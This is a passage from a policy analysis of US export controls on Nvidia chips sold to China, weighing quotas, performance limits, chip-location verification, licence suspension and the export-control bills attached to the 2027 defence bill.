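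The Trump administration says it is combining sales with strict enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that Washington had curtailed remote access, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). In the best case, enforcement keeps smuggled chips expensive, licences give buyers a legal alternative, and investigators can concentrate on Blackwells.

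Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a ban with strict enforcement. She summed up the bills now before Congress as a ban on sending China chips or the equipment to make them, plus a requirement to tag every chip that leaves the United States (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of protecting loopholes that China can exploit. A strict ban adds no licensed compute and gives smugglers no new legal chips to hide theirs among. Its main drawback is the high black-market price, which draws in new smugglers.

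American policy towards the H100 and the first Blackwells came close to a poorly enforced ban, which nobody defends as a goal. The policy still made Chinese developers pay a premium and deal with unreliable sellers, and it cost the government little.

### A limit that rises over time

A fixed performance limit makes legal chips less attractive every year. If top speeds keep doubling every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit work, the best chip will go from 2.3 times as fast as the H200 to about 4.6 times by spring 2028 and 9.2 times by autumn 2029. Under the White House plan to keep approved buyers about 18 months behind, the best chip would stay 2^(1.5/1.43), or about 2.1, times as fast as the best legal one. A buyer in 2029 would then face much the same choice between legal and smuggled chips as a buyer today.

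But the compute in each licensed chip would also double every 1.43 years. A yearly quota of 200,000 chips would supply 200,000 H100e at first, 400,000 after one doubling and 800,000 after two. Smuggled chips would improve too, so each licensed chip might displace more smuggled compute, but at a displacement rate of 0.2, four-fifths of every increase would still add to China's total. Washington could set the quota in H100e instead of chips, but it would then have to halve the number of chips with each doubling, which would leave more buyers for smugglers to supply.

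In the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group describes, the export limit follows Huawei's progress rather than America's. The reasoning is that the United States gains little by refusing to sell what China can make for itself. The Biden administration had rejected this in favour of a "freeze-in-place" approach, which fixed the limit and let the gap with American chips grow.

The sliding scale is poorly suited to reducing smuggling because it ties the limit on legal chips to Huawei's Ascend, while someone who wants a smuggled B300 compares the legal chip with the B300. If Huawei stalled, the limit would stall too, and smuggled chips would become more attractive. If Huawei advanced, Beijing would get better American chips as well as better domestic ones, which Rhodium warns would give it another reason to support its own chipmakers. The H200 decision went beyond the sliding scale, since no Chinese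 chip matched the H200.

Either version works only if buyers trust Washington to keep to the schedule. Beijing can also keep the better chips out, and by subtler means than a customs freeze. Rhodium points to 2024 energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing the H20.

### Small quotas for approved buyers

A small quota limits how much compute the sales can add, so the choice of buyers matters most. The displacement rate of 0.2 is based on the assumption that 40 percent of licensed compute replaces smuggled purchases. If 80 percent did, the rate would be 0.4. The quota would therefore displace the most smuggling if the chips went to the smugglers' customers, such as data-centre operators in western China. BIS has instead approved mainly large technology companies, which already avoid owning smuggled hardware.

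Giving known customers of smugglers priority in licensed sales would reward them for buying smuggled chips, and other companies would have a reason to buy them too, to qualify. A better option might be to license a large cloud company on condition that it rents some of the chips to smaller firms by the hour, though someone would have to check that it did.

Small quotas also leave many buyers without chips, which keeps resale prices high. A licensed buyer that resold H200s at the price the military-linked university in Xi'an paid could make nearly $28,000 on each, so it might apply through several affiliates or front companies and sell the chips it didn't need. Beijing can overrule the choice of buyers, because it decides which approved companies may import. It has favoured leading model developers, so chips meant to draw customers away from smugglers might go to companies that never bought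 smuggled ones.

### Licences that depend on location checks

A licence could require the buyer to keep proving that the chips are where they should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that regulators could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. The table gives the paper's ratings for five of these methods and adds how each might fail for licensed chips in China.

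| Check | Rated effectiveness | What a buyer could do | What Beijing could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Show dummy servers | Keep inspectors out |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Stage the scene or fake the video | Forbid filming |
| Short-notice return of randomly chosen chips | High | Report the chips as broken or lost | Stop the chips leaving China |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | High | Keep the chip in place and rent it to a forbidden user | Block the servers |
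| Audit of a cloud company's customers | Medium | Hide one user behind another | Withhold the records |

The timing check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A chip that answers a server within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip diverted from Malaysia to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The owner can delay a reply, but can make it arrive sooner only by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from somewhere closer.

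Timing is therefore a good check on chips sold to Malaysia but a weaker one on chips licensed for China. BIS would need trusted servers inside China, close to the approved sites, to tell an approved data centre in Guizhou from a weapons laboratory in another province. Beijing has already cited security concerns about the H20, and it would object more strongly to chips that report their location to Americans.

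Return requests don't require American inspectors in China, and an auditor can test whether the returned chip works. A small sample is also enough. If a buyer has resold 5 percent of its chips, a request for 50 chosen at random has a 92 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has resold 1 percent, the chance falls to 39 percent, and the auditor would have to request about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance. For a company with 150,000 licensed chips, 1 percent is 1,500 H200s, enough for a substantial military project.

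BIS could not do all this checking itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources. They suggest private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. This would not be a large step for BIS, because the January rule already uses independent laboratories to test chips before export. However, an auditor working in China would need Beijing's permission.

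Nvidia has moved in the same direction. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. The software had previously been optional. The requirement should help most with diversion from third countries, where these companies are common. It will do little to stop smugglers who don't intend to become long-term Nvidia customers.

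### Suspending sales when chips go missing

BIS can already suspend or revoke an export licence. Requiring it to do so when investigators find diversion would make the threat more credible, and the threat could be a strong deterrent. Suppose a buyer is still waiting for 100,000 licensed chips and values each at $28,000 more than its price. Losing them would cost the buyer $2.8 billion. Reselling 1,000 chips would earn it about $28 million, so resale isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 1 percent.

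A company that expects no more deliveries has nothing to lose from a suspension. This applies to a front company with one order and to a large buyer that expects Washington or Beijing to end the sales soon. The threat of suspension is weak for everyone at present because Nvidia is not shipping any H200s. A suspension rule would work best alongside dependable licences, since it needs a steady supply of legal chips to withhold.

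BIS would also have to decide whom to suspend. Halting sales to a single buyer requires evidence of where a particular chip came from, which the records in the Xi'an case didn't provide. Halting all sales to China requires less evidence but punishes honest buyers, some of whom would turn to smugglers. Beijing might welcome a general halt if it wanted more customers for Huawei.

If Beijing did want the chips, it could retaliate against a suspension. According to Rhodium Group, China restricted licences for rare earths and magnets during the 2025 trade dispute, threatening foreign production lines. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that the United States had let H20 sales resume in return for access to the magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Officials who use chip licences in trade negotiations may be reluctant to suspend them over a few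 hundred missing servers. The main advantage of an automatic rule is that it would limit their discretion, but an administration might oppose it for that reason.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress is close to adding three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, while a Senate motion to begin debate on its own version failed on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Leaders of both chambers have since worked on a joint text. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico reporting relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the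 measures needed to join the package. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so its details may differ from the earlier versions below.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) matters most for licensed sales. As introduced in April, it would require BIS to refuse licences for data-centre chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling as in the January rule, so the H200 would remain eligible. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit would be 4,800 or lower, so Nvidia couldn't design a new chip to fit just under the higher ceiling. Commerce could not change the limits until two years after it had given Congress a national AI strategy, so a limit that rose every 18 months would be impossible before then.

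The April text would also cancel existing licences for these chips and bar new ones until two weeks after Congress received the strategy. After that, Congress would see each proposed licence at least 30 days before approval. Commerce would have to certify that the government had no information linking the buyer, even indirectly, to Chinese military capabilities. The Pentagon lists several approved H200 buyers as alleged Chinese military companies, so this requirement could effectively ban sales to them.

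The version meant for the Senate's defence bill appears milder. It would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months and require Commerce to certify that sales of weaker ones won't reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators had shortened the ban from two years (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for a defence bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry.

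Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which is not among the three, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped from that year's defence bill. Banks's office says the January rule adopted the act's core principles, and the rule's conditions on American supply support this claim. The MATCH Act, which is in the package, covers chipmaking equipment and would affect smuggling only indirectly, by limiting how many chips Huawei can offer as an alternative.

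The Chip Security Act comes closest to making sales depend on enforcement. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In June its sponsor, Huizenga, offered a version for the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for AI chips exported to or transferred within any foreign country. Audits, sworn inventories and timing checks would all qualify. Commerce could not use the act to demand kill switches or hardware changes, and it could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

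That version would also let Commerce recommend looser limits on where companies may send chips that carry such mechanisms. Sellers would then have a commercial reason to accept checks, which is the bargain supporters of conditional licences want. But Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a single mechanism could be enough and that "periodic" audits may give owners time to prepare.

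The act is also better suited to detecting smuggling than to monitoring licensed sales. Its mechanisms have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China, but a licensed H200 is already there legally. To detect resale, Commerce would also need to know which building the chip is in and who is using it. The June text would let Commerce keep a record of both, but collecting reliable information inside China would still require cooperation from the buyer and Beijing.
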